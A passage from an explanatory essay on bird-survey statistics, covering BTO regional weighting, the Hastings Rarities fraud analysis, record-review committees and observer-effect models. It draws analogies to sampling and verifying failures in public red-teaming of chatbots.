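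BTO uses this information to estimate population densities. To calculate trends, it adds up the birds in all the bands for each visit and uses the higher of the two totals. The trends therefore still depend on volunteers detecting about the same proportion of birds from year to year.

### Weighting the regions

Because BTO surveys some regions more heavily than others, a simple average over all the squares would mostly describe places with many birdwatchers. BTO corrects for this by giving each surveyed square a weight equal to the number of squares in its region divided by the number surveyed there. Take two imaginary regions of equal size:

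| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Squares in the region | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Squares surveyed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Average birds per surveyed square | 10 | 2 |
| Weight of each surveyed square | 10 | 100 |

Volunteers count 10,000 birds in region A and 200 in region B. The raw average is 10,200 ÷ 1,100, or about 9.3 birds a square. With the weights, it is

(10 × 10,000 + 100 × 200) ÷ (10 × 1,000 + 100 × 100) = 120,000 ÷ 20,000 = 6.

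This is the right answer for two regions of equal size with averages of 10 and 2.

The weights also matter for trends. Suppose that the average in region A falls from 10 to 9 and the average in region B rises from 2 to 3. The total population has not changed, and the weighted average is still 6. But the raw average falls from 9.3 to 8.5, so an analyst who forgot the weights would report a decline of about 9%.

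Weighting makes the estimate in this example less precise, because the 100 squares in region B determine half of the result and a few odd counts there have a large effect. If counts vary equally in both regions, the estimate from all 1,100 squares is only about as precise as one from 364 squares split evenly between the regions.

Freeman and colleagues demonstrated the correction on an invented country with four regions, one of which had twice as many squares as the others but no more surveyors. Weighting recovered the true trend, but the error without it was tiny, with an index of 0.273 instead of 0.270 for the first year. They also compared real weighted and unweighted trends in southern Britain by eye and saw little difference for most species. Weighting should matter more across the whole UK, where regional trends differ more.

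### Seven years of both surveys

BTO ran the old and new surveys together from 1994 to 2000. Without that overlap, nobody could have told whether a jump in an index came from a real change in bird numbers or from the new method, because the census estimated territories while the new survey counts individual birds along a line.

The comparison that Freeman and colleagues made in 2002, and later published in *Bird Study* as *Modelling population changes using data from different surveys* (2007), rests on a simple model:

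expected count = site effect × year effect

The site effect accounts for differences in bird numbers between sites and for the different units of the two surveys. The year effects form the index. The researchers fitted the model once with separate year effects for each survey and once with shared year effects. If the shared version fitted the counts almost as well, they concluded that the surveys agreed. They limited this test to southern Britain, roughly England south of the Humber and east of the Severn, where most of the census plots were.

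Of the 73 species, 66 showed no significant difference. The exceptions were the Pheasant, Stock Dove, Wren, Robin, Blackbird, Chiffchaff and Chaffinch. With 73 tests at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about four significant differences.

The differences for the Wren, Robin, Blackbird and Chaffinch hardly matter. These birds are so common that the test could detect very small discrepancies, and the correlation between the two Wren indices was 0.99. The differences for the Pheasant and Stock Dove are harder to explain. *Ensuring Continuity* (Freeman, Noble and colleagues, 2003) reports that Pheasants increased markedly on the random squares but stayed steady on the census plots, while Stock Doves did the reverse. The Coal Tit's trends also differed when the comparison used the census's full run of data, perhaps because volunteers had rarely chosen plots in conifer forests, where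 Coal Tits may have fared differently.

For the Curlew, Sparrowhawk and Tree Sparrow, the test showed no significant difference between the two indices even though they were negatively correlated, probably because the surveys had too few sites with these birds. Freeman and colleagues therefore advise caution with the joint indices for these species, and they looked at the graphs as well as the test results before deciding what to combine.

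Less reassuringly, in the new survey alone, trends differed significantly between squares inside and outside southern Britain for 38 of the 73 species. An earlier analysis, described in BTO's *Joint trends*, had put the proportion at 40%. Willow Warbler numbers inside and outside the area tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.60. So for about half the species, a trend from the old plots could not represent the whole UK.

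The two comparisons suggest that the census's uneven geography distorted its trends more than volunteers' preference for good sites did. Within southern Britain, plots that volunteers had chosen gave much the same trends as random squares. The distortion was serious mainly in regions where volunteers had chosen very few plots.

Freeman and colleagues recommended a joint index for the whole UK only where the surveys agreed with each other and the regions did too. If only the regions differed, the joint index should cover southern Britain alone. If the surveys differed in a biologically important way, analysts should keep them separate. They also advised using all seven years of overlap to join the surveys, because one unusual year could shift the whole index after the join.

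The joint indices mostly follow the new survey, which had 2,248 squares in 2000, compared with 212 census plots. The Tawny Owl is an exception because the smaller but more intensive census supplied more information about it. The owl is active at night, so volunteers tend to miss it on the new survey's two morning walks.

Where regional trends matched in the 1990s, BTO can extend the joint UK index back to the 1960s only by assuming that they also matched then. It cannot test this assumption because it has too few early counts from the north and west.

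A developer that changes its protocol for testing AI models can avoid this difficulty if it has kept an old model. Volunteers can test that model under both the old rules and the new ones, whereas BTO could not go back and count birds on random squares in 1965. The overlap also need not last seven years, because volunteers using the old rules and volunteers using the new ones can test the same version in the same week.

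### What random squares cost

Volunteers who accept a random square give up the pleasure of choosing where to watch birds. Heywood's *The Breeding Bird Survey 2025 incorporating the Waterways Breeding Bird Survey* mentions one volunteer who counted birds in Wigan town centre every year from the start of the survey until retiring, and another who has spent 23 years surveying a square that includes part of Blackpool Pleasure Beach. The richest square in 2025, in north Wiltshire, had 69 species, while eight squares had only two each.

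Heywood calls these poor squares equally important, and statistically they are. If volunteers could swap dull squares for better ones, the survey would soon consist of places that birdwatchers like. Greenwood, however, argues that organisers have to consider volunteers' motives, and recording only two species in a morning is a lot to ask of someone who volunteered to see birds.

The survey has grown despite random allocation, from 838 volunteers and 1,569 squares in 1994 to 2,823 volunteers and a record 4,058 squares in 2025. But it also takes only about six hours of fieldwork a year, far less than the old census, so the lighter workload may have attracted more people than the lack of choice put off.

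Volunteers still take up squares unevenly. England has a little over half of the UK's land but had 71% of the squares surveyed in 2025, and many remote squares have no volunteer. BTO keeps unclaimed squares on its list to preserve the random design, and removes a square only if nobody could ever survey it.

BTO has tried several ways to fill the gaps. Since 2017 it has offered selected remote squares to "Upland Rovers", who need to survey them only once, and volunteers covered 89 of these in 2025. A square contributes to the trends only after people have surveyed it in at least two years, so a single visit is of limited use until someone surveys the square again. In Northern Ireland, the government's environment agency pays professionals to survey squares. Training helps too, though only 31 of the 99 people who came to sessions in Wales in early 2025 took on a square that season.

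Weighting corrects for a region with too few surveyed squares, but it assumes that those squares resemble the rest of the region. If volunteers cover the valleys and skip the hilltops, the estimate for the whole region will be based on valley counts alone.

BTO does not always rely on the correction. During the pandemic in 2020, the number of squares surveyed fell by 40% in England, 74% in Scotland and 81% in Wales compared with 2019. BTO leaves that year's data out of its trends, along with the data from 2001, when foot-and-mouth disease closed much of the countryside. It estimates the missing points from the years on either side.

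### What an AI test would sample from

A random sample requires a list of everything that could be in it, called a sampling frame. The national grid gives BTO an excellent one, because the list is complete, the squares are all the same size, and a square from 1994 is still in the same place.

To make a comparable estimate of how often chatbots fail, an organiser would have to sample from at least users, tasks, languages and model versions. There is no agreed list of these.

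The company that runs a chatbot can list its accounts, but outsiders usually can't, and an account is not quite the same as a person. Tasks have no natural unit, so "medical advice" might count as one task or ten thousand, and a small change in wording can change the chatbot's answer. Languages are easier to list, though people mix them within a conversation. Model versions change during testing, and the same model may behave differently in another product.

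Combining the lists makes the problem much larger. For example, four groups of users, 20 kinds of task, 30 languages and five model versions make 12,000 combinations. If each volunteer took one, even an event with as many volunteers as the Breeding Bird Survey would leave most of them untested. The organiser would have to merge categories or leave some out, and the failure rate would depend on those decisions.

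Weighting would also require the number of chatbot conversations in each category, just as BTO needs the number of squares in each region. A company could estimate those numbers from its logs for one product over one period. The logs would describe past use, so they would be a poor guide to new uses or to rare but determined attacks.

An organiser can still publish a limited list of tasks and assign tasks from it at random. If volunteers test 500 everyday tasks in ten languages on one named version of a model, the failure rate applies only to those tasks, languages and version. It may not hold for all chatbot use, just as results from BTO's southern plots might not have held for the whole country. BTO had a national survey to check its results against, but there is no equivalent for chatbot use.

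## The Hastings Rarities and the review of bird records

Choosing survey squares at random protects against uneven coverage but not against false reports. The best-known British case is a series of rare-bird records from around Hastings, on the south coast of England, between 1892 and 1930. Ornithologists accepted most of the records for decades. In August 1962, the journal *British Birds* devoted a whole issue to explaining why they should be struck out.

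### A remarkable place for rare birds

In the early twentieth century, ornithologists seldom trusted a report of a rare bird unless someone had shot the bird. Wealthy collectors competed for specimens taken in Britain and usually bought them through taxidermists. Many of the Hastings birds passed through the shop of George Bristow, a taxidermist and gunsmith in neighbouring St Leonards-on-Sea.

Between 1903 and 1916, ornithologists added 49 species and visiting subspecies to the British List, the official list of birds recorded in the country. According to *British Birds*, 32 of them came from the Hastings area. The area's Nutcracker records were also odd. Until December 1911, every Nutcracker reported there that century belonged to a thick-billed race that rarely wanders. That year, a widely noticed invasion of Europe by the slender-billed race from Siberia showed ornithologists which kind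 was likely to reach Britain. From 1912, every Nutcracker reported from Hastings was slender-billed.

Several ornithologists had doubts at the time. In 1916 Witherby told Bristow that *British Birds* would accept further rarities only if Norman Ticehurst, a respected local ornithologist, had examined the birds when they were freshly dead. The number of records soon dropped sharply. But Witherby and his colleagues let most of the earlier records stand, partly because reopening them risked a lawsuit. The standard handbook therefore accepted an Olivaceous Warbler shot in 1915 and rejected two from 1920, although the evidence for all three was equally weak.

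### Nelder's test

The statistician John Nelder looked for signs of problems in the records themselves. In *A statistical examination of the Hastings Rarities*, he divided Kent and Sussex into three areas: the land within about 20 miles of Hastings Pier, the rest of Sussex and the rest of Kent. He also split the years into two periods, 1895–1924 and 1925–1954, which gave him six groups of records to compare. He left out any record that lacked a named observer or that an earlier author had doubted.

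Nelder counted 1,015 occurrences, treating birds of one species found close together within a few days as one. He sorted them by how many English records each species had in the handbook.

| English records of the species | Hastings, 1895–1924 | Other five groups combined |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 243 | 125 |
| 20 to 99 | 108 | 119 |
| Too many for the handbook to list | 165 | 255 |
| Total | 516 | 499 |

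He tested the proportions of different kinds of rarity rather than the total of 516. He had picked out Hastings because its total was so high, so testing the total would have been circular, and nobody knew how many people had been out looking. If more people search, or search harder, they should find more rarities of every kind, and the rarest species' share should stay about the same. In the rest of Kent, the number of occurrences rose from 44 in the first period to 107 in the second, but the rarest species made up about a quarter both times.

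The rarest species made up 243 of the 516 occurrences at Hastings in the first period, or 47%. Nelder measured the discrepancy with a chi-squared test, which compares each count with the count expected if the proportions were equal. The rarest species accounted for 368 of all 1,015 occurrences, so the expected count for Hastings was about 516 × 368 ÷ 1,015 = 187. Squaring the difference between 243 and 187 and dividing by the expected count gives about 16.7. Adding the results for all six counts in the table gives 57.4. Chance alone would produce a total above 6 only 5% of the time.

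The other five groups agreed closely with each other. Their chi-squared value was 3.55, whereas chance alone would give 8 on average. They included Hastings after 1924, so the place was not permanently unusual.

Honest records should also have contained few cases of very rare birds arriving together, since a bird that strays thousands of miles usually arrives alone. In the other five groups, 12% of occurrences of the rarest species involved more than one bird, and only one occurrence involved more than two. At Hastings, 25% involved more than one bird, and 24 occurrences involved more than two. In the rest of Sussex and Kent, the yearly number of occurrences of the rarest species varied about as much as it would if they were independent chance events, whereas at Hastings it soared and then collapsed. Even with the boom in birdwatching after the Second World War, Hastings had at most five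 occurrences of the rarest species in any post-war year, less than a fifth of the number in the peak year.

Nelder concluded that if all the records were genuine, the Hastings observers must have behaved in extraordinary ways, for example by reporting every extreme rarity while ignoring many lesser ones. He thought this very unlikely but not impossible, and called for an investigation.

### Which records went

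Nicholson, by then an editor of *British Birds*, had already spent about seven years on that investigation with James Ferguson-Lees. They listed 542 specimens and more than 50 linked sight records, and recommended discarding each record unless someone could make a case for it. Sixteen species and 13 subspecies lost their places on the British List.

They doubted whether the birds had died near Hastings. They did not think anyone had disguised the specimens, which experts had identified correctly. Only 70 of the 542 specimens came with the name of the person who had shot or found them, and most of those names could not be traced. Known ornithologists had apparently seen only about 16 of the birds alive. Yet the reviewers of the day had accepted 485 of the specimens, nearly 90%.

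The decision upset many older ornithologists. Ticehurst protested that he and his colleagues had constantly watched for fraud. James Harrison, a doctor and bird collector, defended Bristow in a book in 1968. The defenders had several good points:

- Eleven local ornithologists had examined 283 of the specimens when they were freshly dead or newly mounted, although two men accounted for 186 of these inspections.
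- Small birds decay quickly, and nobody had modern freezers. Importing them secretly for 30 years would have been difficult, especially during the First World War, when 118 of the records occurred.
- Bristow said the records declined after 1916 because many of the men who supplied him had gone to war. But the numbers did not recover afterwards.
- Collectors around Hastings competed to publish the rarest birds and may not have bothered to report lesser rarities.

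The last point damages Nelder's argument most, because he analysed published records, which can differ from the birds that were actually there. Selective reporting could produce too many extreme rarities without any fraud. It could also produce too many flocks, since a flock makes a better story than a single bird. Selective reporting explains the Nutcrackers less well. Nelder's test is good evidence that something other than ordinary birdwatching produced the Hastings records, but it cannot distinguish fraud from selective reporting or identify who was responsible. No one proved that Bristow had committed fraud.

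Nicholson and his colleagues answered their critics in *The Hastings Rarities again* (1969). They now accepted that up to about 250 of the 542 specimens could be genuine. Discarding the whole list may therefore have removed almost as many true records as false ones. Nobody seems to have systematically re-examined each specimen.

BTO's *The Hastings Rarities Affair* notes that most of the species removed from the British List have since returned to it because of other records. One example is the Terek Sandpiper, a wader from northern Eurasia. All seven British records up to 1950 came from the Hastings area. The species now visits often enough that three years without a record is the longest gap since the 1960s, according to the British Birds Rarities Committee's *Report on rare birds in Great Britain in 2023* (2024).

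Later records of the disputed species prove that these birds can reach Britain, which makes the old reports easier to believe, but not that any particular Hastings bird was genuine. A dealer who wanted to deceive experts would have chosen species that might plausibly turn up, so some would probably have arrived later even if the original records were fraudulent. Later records are stronger evidence that the Hastings records were genuine when they come from the same area. Observers have since found about 70% of the disputed species in Kent or Sussex, but over many more years and with far more people looking.

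### How reviewers check records now

By the late 1950s, better field guides and more birdwatchers had produced so many records that, according to an editorial in *British Birds*, they had "swamped the system for dealing with them". The British Birds Rarities Committee began work in 1959. It had about 370 records to consider for 1958 and more than 500 for 1960.

An observer normally sends a report to the county recorder, a local expert who maintains the area's bird records. The recorder or a county committee assesses reports of locally scarce birds and passes reports of national rarities to the Rarities Committee, whose ten voting members assess about 290 to 300 species and subspecies. A separate committee of the British Ornithologists' Union decides whether to add new birds to the British List. The two committees can disagree. The Rarities Committee accepted a report of a Trindade Petrel,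 a seabird from the South Atlantic, after two long rounds of review, but the Union's committee did not accept the identification and sent the report back for another round.

In 1962, Nicholson and Ferguson-Lees described what reviewers wanted from an observer. The most important evidence was notes made on the spot, before the observer had looked at a book. They should describe:

- the bird's plumage, bill, legs, shape and calls, and its size compared with other birds nearby
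- the distance, the light and whether the observer used binoculars
- how the bird behaved and what kind of ground it was on
- whether the observer had seen the species before

Reviewers had learned to recognise descriptions that someone had improved afterwards. One account of a White-winged Lark near Rye in 1915 echoed the wording of the standard textbook. Today observers often send photographs or sound recordings, and the committee can consult specialists in DNA, sound and museum specimens. The committee also asks whether anyone has seen the same bird elsewhere, so that it does not count one travelling bird several times.

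Reviewers can also leave a record undecided. Northumberland and Tyneside Bird Club's *2024 CRC notice as of 31st May 2025* (2025) lists one Turtle Dove as accepted and another as "not proven", which means that the evidence was insufficient, not that the observer is accused of a mistake. Because reviewers also submit reports, some committees guard against conflicts of interest. According to Birds New Zealand's *Records Appraisal Committee annual report for 2024* (2025), a co-opted outsider assesses reports submitted by committee members.

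eBird receives too many records for expert committees to read them all, so it checks them with automatic filters first. Kelling explains that volunteer reviewers set the filters for each region. Each filter lists the species expected at that place and time of year, with a maximum count for each. It flags any species not on the list and any count above the maximum. The Vermont Center for Ecostudies gives the example of a checklist with more than nine Veeries, a kind of thrush, in the breeding season. A local expert then reviews the flagged record and may accept it immediately or ask for details. BirdTrack, the online recording scheme that BTO runs with other bird organisations, also combines automatic checks with review by people such as county recorders.

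Setting the filters requires local knowledge. Virginia had only about 20 regional filters in 2015, according to the Virginia Department of Wildlife Resources, and a filter that ignores altitude will flag ordinary mountain birds as unusual. Reviewers sometimes tighten the filters during mass public counts because beginners are more likely to confuse similar species. An organiser of a public red-teaming event might also tighten the filters so that more newcomers' reports go to a human reviewer.

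### What review misses

A filter can catch only reports that look unlikely. Suppose birdwatchers report 10,000 Cooper's Hawks in places where they are common, but 5% of these birds are Sharp-shinned Hawks, which look similar and are also common there. The filter passes all 500 mistakes. The birdwatchers also send in 20 reports of a very rare bird, and half are wrong. A perfect reviewer would remove those ten reports, leaving 500 of the 510 errors in the data.

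*eBird data will never be reliable for some species* (2025), a personal blog post, argues that nobody can measure this kind of error from photographs. Observers can correct their own mistakes when they look at a photograph, other people may correct them later, and image-recognition software has checked uploads since April 2025. The photographed records are therefore probably more accurate than the sight records, which get none of these checks. The title overstates the case, because experts could test a sample of observers in the field, although that would cost much more than checking photographs.

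Reviewers also can't assess records that nobody sends them. The Northumberland list includes a possible rare scoter, a sea duck, marked "Observer not submitting". The Rarities Committee thanks county recorders for following up such reports, but recorders can follow up only the ones they have heard about.

Strict review also rejects some correct reports of unexpected species. Suppose a committee receives 402 reports of species never before seen in the country, of which 2 are correct and 400 are mistaken. Half of the correct reports and 1% of the mistaken ones have a convincing description, so the committee has five convincing reports, only one of them correct. If it rejects all five, it will be right about four but lose the only well-described discovery. Photographs help because a convincing photograph is much harder to produce by mistake than a convincing description.

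Reviewing takes skilled people a lot of time. *Improving Data Quality in eBird*, a summary of the presentation in which Kelling described the filters, puts the total at almost 23 million observations reviewed in more than 190,000 hours since 2002. That is about 30 seconds per observation, which may be enough for a familiar bird slightly out of season but not for a difficult one. Since researchers published new work on telling two similar stonechats apart, the Rarities Committee has wanted to re-examine some 430 old records of them, but it has not yet been able to start.

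Harrop, Collinson and Melling argue in *What the eye doesn't see* that fraud has always been uncommon in ornithology but has never gone away, and probably continues on a small scale. It is difficult to catch one record at a time. Many of the Hastings records looked acceptable individually, and the pattern became obvious only when Nelder put hundreds of them together and compared them with records from elsewhere. A red-teaming organiser could likewise compare each tester's mix of reports with everyone else's. An unusual mix would justify a closer look, but it might come from an unusually skilled tester.

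### Checking a reported AI failure

A bird has usually gone by the time a reviewer reads about it, but a report of a chatbot's failure may come with the full conversation. The reviewer can then read exactly what the tester read instead of relying on the tester's memory. Reviewers may still disagree about whether an answer was harmful.

The Hastings specimens were real birds with doubtful origins. Similarly, a screenshot can show a chatbot's real answer but omit the earlier message in which the tester asked it to play a villain. A tester may also name the wrong model or edit the text. The best protection is for the organiser to record conversations on its own system. The log should include any hidden instructions to the model, its exact version, the date, the settings, and any files or search results it used.

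The reviewer can then try the same conversation again. Seeing the failure recur is strong evidence for the report, but not seeing it is much weaker evidence against the report, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally draws one according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can lead to a completely different answer. Turning this randomness off makes answers more consistent, but small differences in how the computers do the calculations can still change them.

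Suppose a request produces a dangerous answer 2% of the time. The chance that none of 50 reruns produces one is 0.98^50, or about 36%. A reviewer would need 149 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

A single clean rerun should therefore hardly change a reviewer's mind. Say that the reviewer thinks a report is 80% likely to be genuine and that a genuine failure of this kind would recur 5% of the time. After one clean rerun, the probability that the report is genuine is

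(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2) = 0.79.

After 20 clean reruns it is still about 59%.

Large events make this problem worse, because volunteers find many failures that each occur rarely. If they hold 10,000 conversations and one in 1,000 goes wrong, they should see about ten real failures. A reviewer who reran each of those conversations once would probably reproduce none of them.

Model updates also make reports harder to check. A company may change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without changing the product's name. It may even have fixed the failure because of the report. A rerun without the failure on the new version then shows, at most, that the failure has become less common, not that the tester was wrong about the old version. Organisers should therefore rerun reports quickly, on the same version and many times, and publish the result as a count, such as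 3 failures in 200 reruns. If they see none, "not reproduced" is a fairer label than "false", for the same reason that bird recorders use "not proven". If organisers have a complete log of the original conversation, they already know the failure happened and need reruns only to estimate how often it happens.

Full logs would also let reviewers look for failures that testers overlooked, whereas bird recorders generally can't look for birds that observers missed. Suppose testers report nothing wrong in 20,000 conversations, and reviewers read a random sample of 500 and find failures in ten. They can then estimate that about 2% of the 20,000, or roughly 400, contain a failure. The reviewers will miss some failures too, so the true number is probably higher.

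## Correcting for differences between observers

Suppose a survey route passes 40 territories of a songbird. One volunteer detects half of them and counts 20. The next year someone with better hearing takes over, detects 70% and counts 28. The count has risen by 40%, but the number of birds hasn't changed. Reviewing the records would not reveal the problem, because every report in both years is correct.

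Such differences would largely cancel out over thousands of routes if they were random, but not if newcomers tend to be better than the people they replace. Analysts have worked on this problem in both the North American Breeding Bird Survey, which fixes the method in advance, and eBird, which lets birdwatchers go where they like and asks them to record their effort.

### A roadside survey with changing observers

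The North American survey began in 1966 and follows roads, unlike the British survey, whose volunteers walk across randomly chosen squares. Once a year, usually in June, a volunteer drives a 39.4-km route, starting half an hour before sunrise. They stop 50 times and spend three minutes at each stop counting every bird they see or hear within 400 metres. Volunteers cover about 2,500 of the survey's more than 5,100 routes each year, according to *Analysis of the North American Breeding Bird Survey Using Hierarchical Models* (Sauer and Link, 2011).

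*The role of observer bias in the North American Breeding Bird Survey* (1981) judged that well-trained observers were mostly comparable in ability. Sauer, Peterjohn and Link (1994) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Observer Differences in the North American Breeding Bird Survey*. Of the 2,293 routes they found with more than five years of surveys, only 367 had the same observer throughout, and the rest had between 2 and 11.

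Their basic test compared changes in the count when the same person returned to a route with changes when someone new took over. If observers were interchangeable, the changes should be about the same size. For the total number of species, the change was larger with a new observer on 63.6% of routes, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Changing observers had a statistically significant effect for about half of the 369 individual species they examined.

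Part of this could reflect real changes in bird numbers. Routes often went uncovered before a new observer took over, so the average gap between counts was 2.67 years when the observer changed and 1.08 years when the observer didn't. But the effect was still significant for 44% of species after the researchers left out gaps of more than a year.

Some differences between observers have little to do with knowledge of birds. Car odometers vary, so two people may stop in slightly different places, and one may have a clear view of a barn full of swallows while the other doesn't. Some volunteers bring an assistant to write down the sightings, which leaves them more time to look and listen.

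The evidence that newcomers were better is more mixed. Sauer and colleagues estimated how each observer compared with others on the same route, after allowing for trends in bird populations. Observers who started later tended to record more species, with a correlation of 0.50 between starting year and relative performance. A simpler comparison of counts just before and after a change of observer showed much less improvement: the number of species rose more with a new observer on only 53.6% of routes. The two methods also hardly agreed on which species were affected. The general improvement therefore seems fairly secure, but the results for individual species do not seem secure.

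When the analysis ignored who had done the counting, 66.7% of 409 species appeared to be increasing, but only 52.1% did once it corrected for differences between observers. Steep rises and falls showed up either way, so the correction matters most for species whose numbers change slowly.

Sauer and colleagues offer two explanations for the improvement. In the late 1960s the survey suddenly needed many people who could identify birds by song, and there weren't enough of them. The coordinators' quality checks may also have favoured better newcomers, because a coordinator comparing a new volunteer's counts with the previous volunteer's would be more suspicious of lower counts than of higher ones. A red-teaming organiser who dropped testers for finding fewer failures than their predecessors could cause a similar drift, making newer models look worse than they were.

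### The first year on a route

One person's counts can also change over time. Kendall, Peterjohn and Sauer (1996), in *First-Time Observer Effects in the North American Breeding Bird Survey*, calculated the trend on each route twice, once from all the counts and once without each observer's first count there. Leaving out the first counts lowered the average trend for 415 of 459 species. The average reduction was 1.8 percentage points a year, enough for a population to look stable over 20 years while it actually fell by about 30%. (The paper says 40%, but 1.8% a year compounds to about 30%.)

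The published trends were much less affected, because the official method gave less weight to routes where each observer had stayed for only a few years. With that weighting, the median change was 0.28 points a year.

A small first-year effect can greatly distort the trend in a short run of counts. Suppose a volunteer counts 96 birds in the first year and 100 in each later year, although the population is constant. The fitted trend is an increase of about 2% a year if the volunteer stays for three years, but only about 0.2% a year if the volunteer stays for ten.

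Sauer and Link directly estimated the error in observers' first-year counts for 420 species. The counts were about 4% too low on average. They were significantly low for 127 species and significantly high for 21.

Volunteers may improve because they learn more songs, get used to three-minute counts, or remember where along the route particular birds are. Kendall and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. The effect was more common among familiar year-round species than among short-distance migrants, although they had expected the year-round species to show little effect. They recommended better training before the first survey but thought it could never remove the effect entirely, because nobody can know a route before surveying it.

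Leaving out each observer's first count would reduce the bias, but it would also discard good data, making the trend estimates less precise. Kendall and colleagues therefore preferred to keep those counts and include the first-year effect in the statistical model.

### The Link–Sauer model

Link and Sauer (2002), in *A Hierarchical Analysis of Population Change with Application to Cerulean Warblers*, did this with a model that estimates the birds' trend and the observers' differences together. In words, it is

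log(expected count) = region + trend + year + observer on route + first-year effect + noise

The terms mean:

- Region: the usual level of counts in that part of the continent in a chosen base year.
- Trend: the region's average yearly change, multiplied by the number of years since the base year.
- Year: how far one particular year departs from the trend, for example after a hard winter.
- Observer on route: how far one person's counts on one route are above or below the usual level.
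- First-year effect: an adjustment that applies only to an observer's first year.
- Noise: extra scatter, because counts vary more than they would if each bird turned up independently at a constant average rate.

The model uses logarithms because these effects multiply the count. An observer who detects 70% of birds will count 40% more than one who detects 50%, whether there are ten birds or a thousand. Adding a fixed amount to the logarithm of a count multiplies the count by a fixed factor.

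For example, suppose that a typical observer on a typical route counted 20 birds in the base year. Ten years later the trend has been −1% a year (a factor of 0.90) and the birds are having a poor year (0.95). The route has a new observer who counts 40% more than usual (1.40), but this is the observer's first year (0.96). The expected count is

20 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 1.40 × 0.96 = 23.

The raw count has gone up by about 15%. But the model calculates the population index without the last two factors, which relate to the observer, and gets 17, so the population has fallen by about 15%.

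The model treats observer effects as draws from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. As a result, someone who counted a lot of birds on each of two surveys gets a smaller correction than someone who did so on each of 15, because two high counts could easily be luck.

Link and Sauer tried the model on the Cerulean Warbler, a small bird of the forest canopy, using 8,585 counts by 1,306 observers. Three-quarters of the counts were zero. The model estimated a decline of 3.04% a year (95% interval 2.07% to 4.02%) between 1966 and 2000, or about 65% in total. They found little evidence of a first-year effect for this species.

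The bell-shaped distribution is the same for observers of every period, even though later observers seem to have been better. When Link and Sauer let the distribution depend on the year an observer started, the estimated decline became steeper by 0.4 percentage points a year, which they considered a minor change.

The model also assumes that a person's ability stays constant after the first year. People tend to lose high-frequency hearing with age, and some birds have very high-pitched songs. If a volunteer surveys the same route for 30 years and gradually stops hearing one species, the model will treat the hearing loss as a decline in that species.

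Official analysts adopted a very similar model in the United States in 2009 and in Canada for the 2011 data, according to *Estimating Breeding Bird Survey Trends and Annual Indices*. Smith, Binley and colleagues have since built versions that share information between neighbouring regions (*Spatially explicit Bayesian hierarchical models improve estimates of avian population status*, 2023). These versions predicted new observations better for the species tested, and helped most where data were sparse.

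### Why observers have to overlap

No model could correct the two counts at the start of this section without more data, because more birds, a better observer or both would explain the rise from 20 to 28 equally well.

Suppose, however, that another volunteer covers a nearby route in both years and counts 30 each time. If birds on the two routes rise and fall together, the population has probably stayed the same and the new observer explains the jump. If the nearby count also rises from 30 to 42, a real increase in birds explains it. But if both routes get new observers in the same winter, we again can't tell which explanation is right. The model therefore needs enough observers who stay on in years when others are replaced. It also helps when one person surveys a route for many years, because a change in the count during that time can't come from a change of observer.

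Separating an observer's effect on counts from a route's effect requires a different kind of overlap. Two people must cover the same route in the same year, or one person must cover several routes. The North American survey has only one observer per route each year, and typically had only four or five per route over 35 years. Link and Sauer therefore use a single effect for each combination of observer and route. This works for estimating trends because the effects of the observer's skill and the route's habitat both cancel out when the same person returns to the same route.

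This correction cannot show which of two routes has more birds. Someone who counts twice as many birds as a neighbour may hear better or may be surveying a wood with more birds. An organiser comparing two chatbots has this harder problem if one group of volunteers tests the first and another group tests the second.

Random sampling doesn't remove differences between observers. *Bird population trend analyses for a monitoring scheme* (Rieger, Grüneberg and colleagues, 2025) deals with a highly structured survey, yet it still lists differences in expertise and frequent changes of observer among the problems. The paper also discusses "rolling" surveys, in which observers visit each site only once per round. This can cover more places for the same effort, but it leaves fewer repeat visits by the same person for a model to use.

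### Expertise scores in eBird

Many eBird users submit only a few lists. eBird links each list to the user's account and asks for details of effort and whether the list is complete.

Beginners sometimes hesitate over that question because they know they have missed birds. In *eBird science using birdwatcher expertise to make every bird count*, the researcher Alison Johnston admits to the same hesitation and explains that a complete list includes every species the observer could identify, not every species present. A beginner can therefore honestly submit a complete list, but an analyst should infer less from a species missing from it than from one missing from an expert's list.

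Suppose a secretive marsh bird has a 50% chance of being at a site. If it is there, a beginner has a 10% chance of recording it and an expert has a 60% chance. The chance that the bird is there falls only to 47% if the beginner's complete list omits it, but to 29% if the expert's does.

To make this kind of adjustment, an analyst needs to know which observers are experts. eBird doesn't test its users' skill. In *Can Observation Skills of Citizen Scientists Be Estimated Using Species Accumulation Curves?*, Kelling, Johnston and colleagues (2015) instead estimated it from about 826,000 complete lists that users submitted from six regions of the United States.

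A species accumulation curve shows how the number of species on a list grows with the time spent looking. It rises quickly at first, then flattens as the observer runs out of new species to find. Good observers have steeper curves, but so does anyone who goes out in a rich habitat at the right time of year. Kelling and colleagues therefore adjusted for habitat, date, time of day, distance and the number of people in the group.

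They then calculated how many species each person would be expected to report from the same imaginary outing, which started at 7 a.m. on 1 September, lasted one hour and covered 1 km of average habitat. This number is the person's expertise score.

The researchers compared the top-scoring quarter of observers with the bottom-scoring quarter. The two groups recorded easy birds such as the Wild Turkey and Blue Jay at similar rates. They differed most on gulls, which are hard to identify, and on flycatchers and marsh birds, which people often find by sound. Every known expert, such as people who had written identification articles, was in the top quarter. This suggests that the scores reflect skill, although the researchers had no field test to compare them with.

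Many observers' scores also rest on very little evidence. In the lowest quarter, the median observer had submitted between two and five lists, depending on the region. Habitat maps are coarse, so someone who always visits the best corner of a marsh may seem more skilled than someone who walks around all of it.

People reported more species as they submitted more lists, and improved fastest at the beginning. The best-fitting model used the logarithm of the number of lists, so the gain between the first and tenth lists equals the gain between the tenth and hundredth. Kelling and colleagues interpret this as people learning to find and identify birds. Some of the gain may come from learning where to go.

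To see whether the scores were useful, the researchers built 120 models, covering 20 species in each of the six regions, to predict whether a list would include a given species. They fitted each model to 90% of the lists and tested it on the other 10%. Adding the expertise score made 93% of the models better at ranking lists with the species above lists without it, and improved 88% of them on a measure of agreement beyond chance. In the few cases where predictions got worse, the difference was small.

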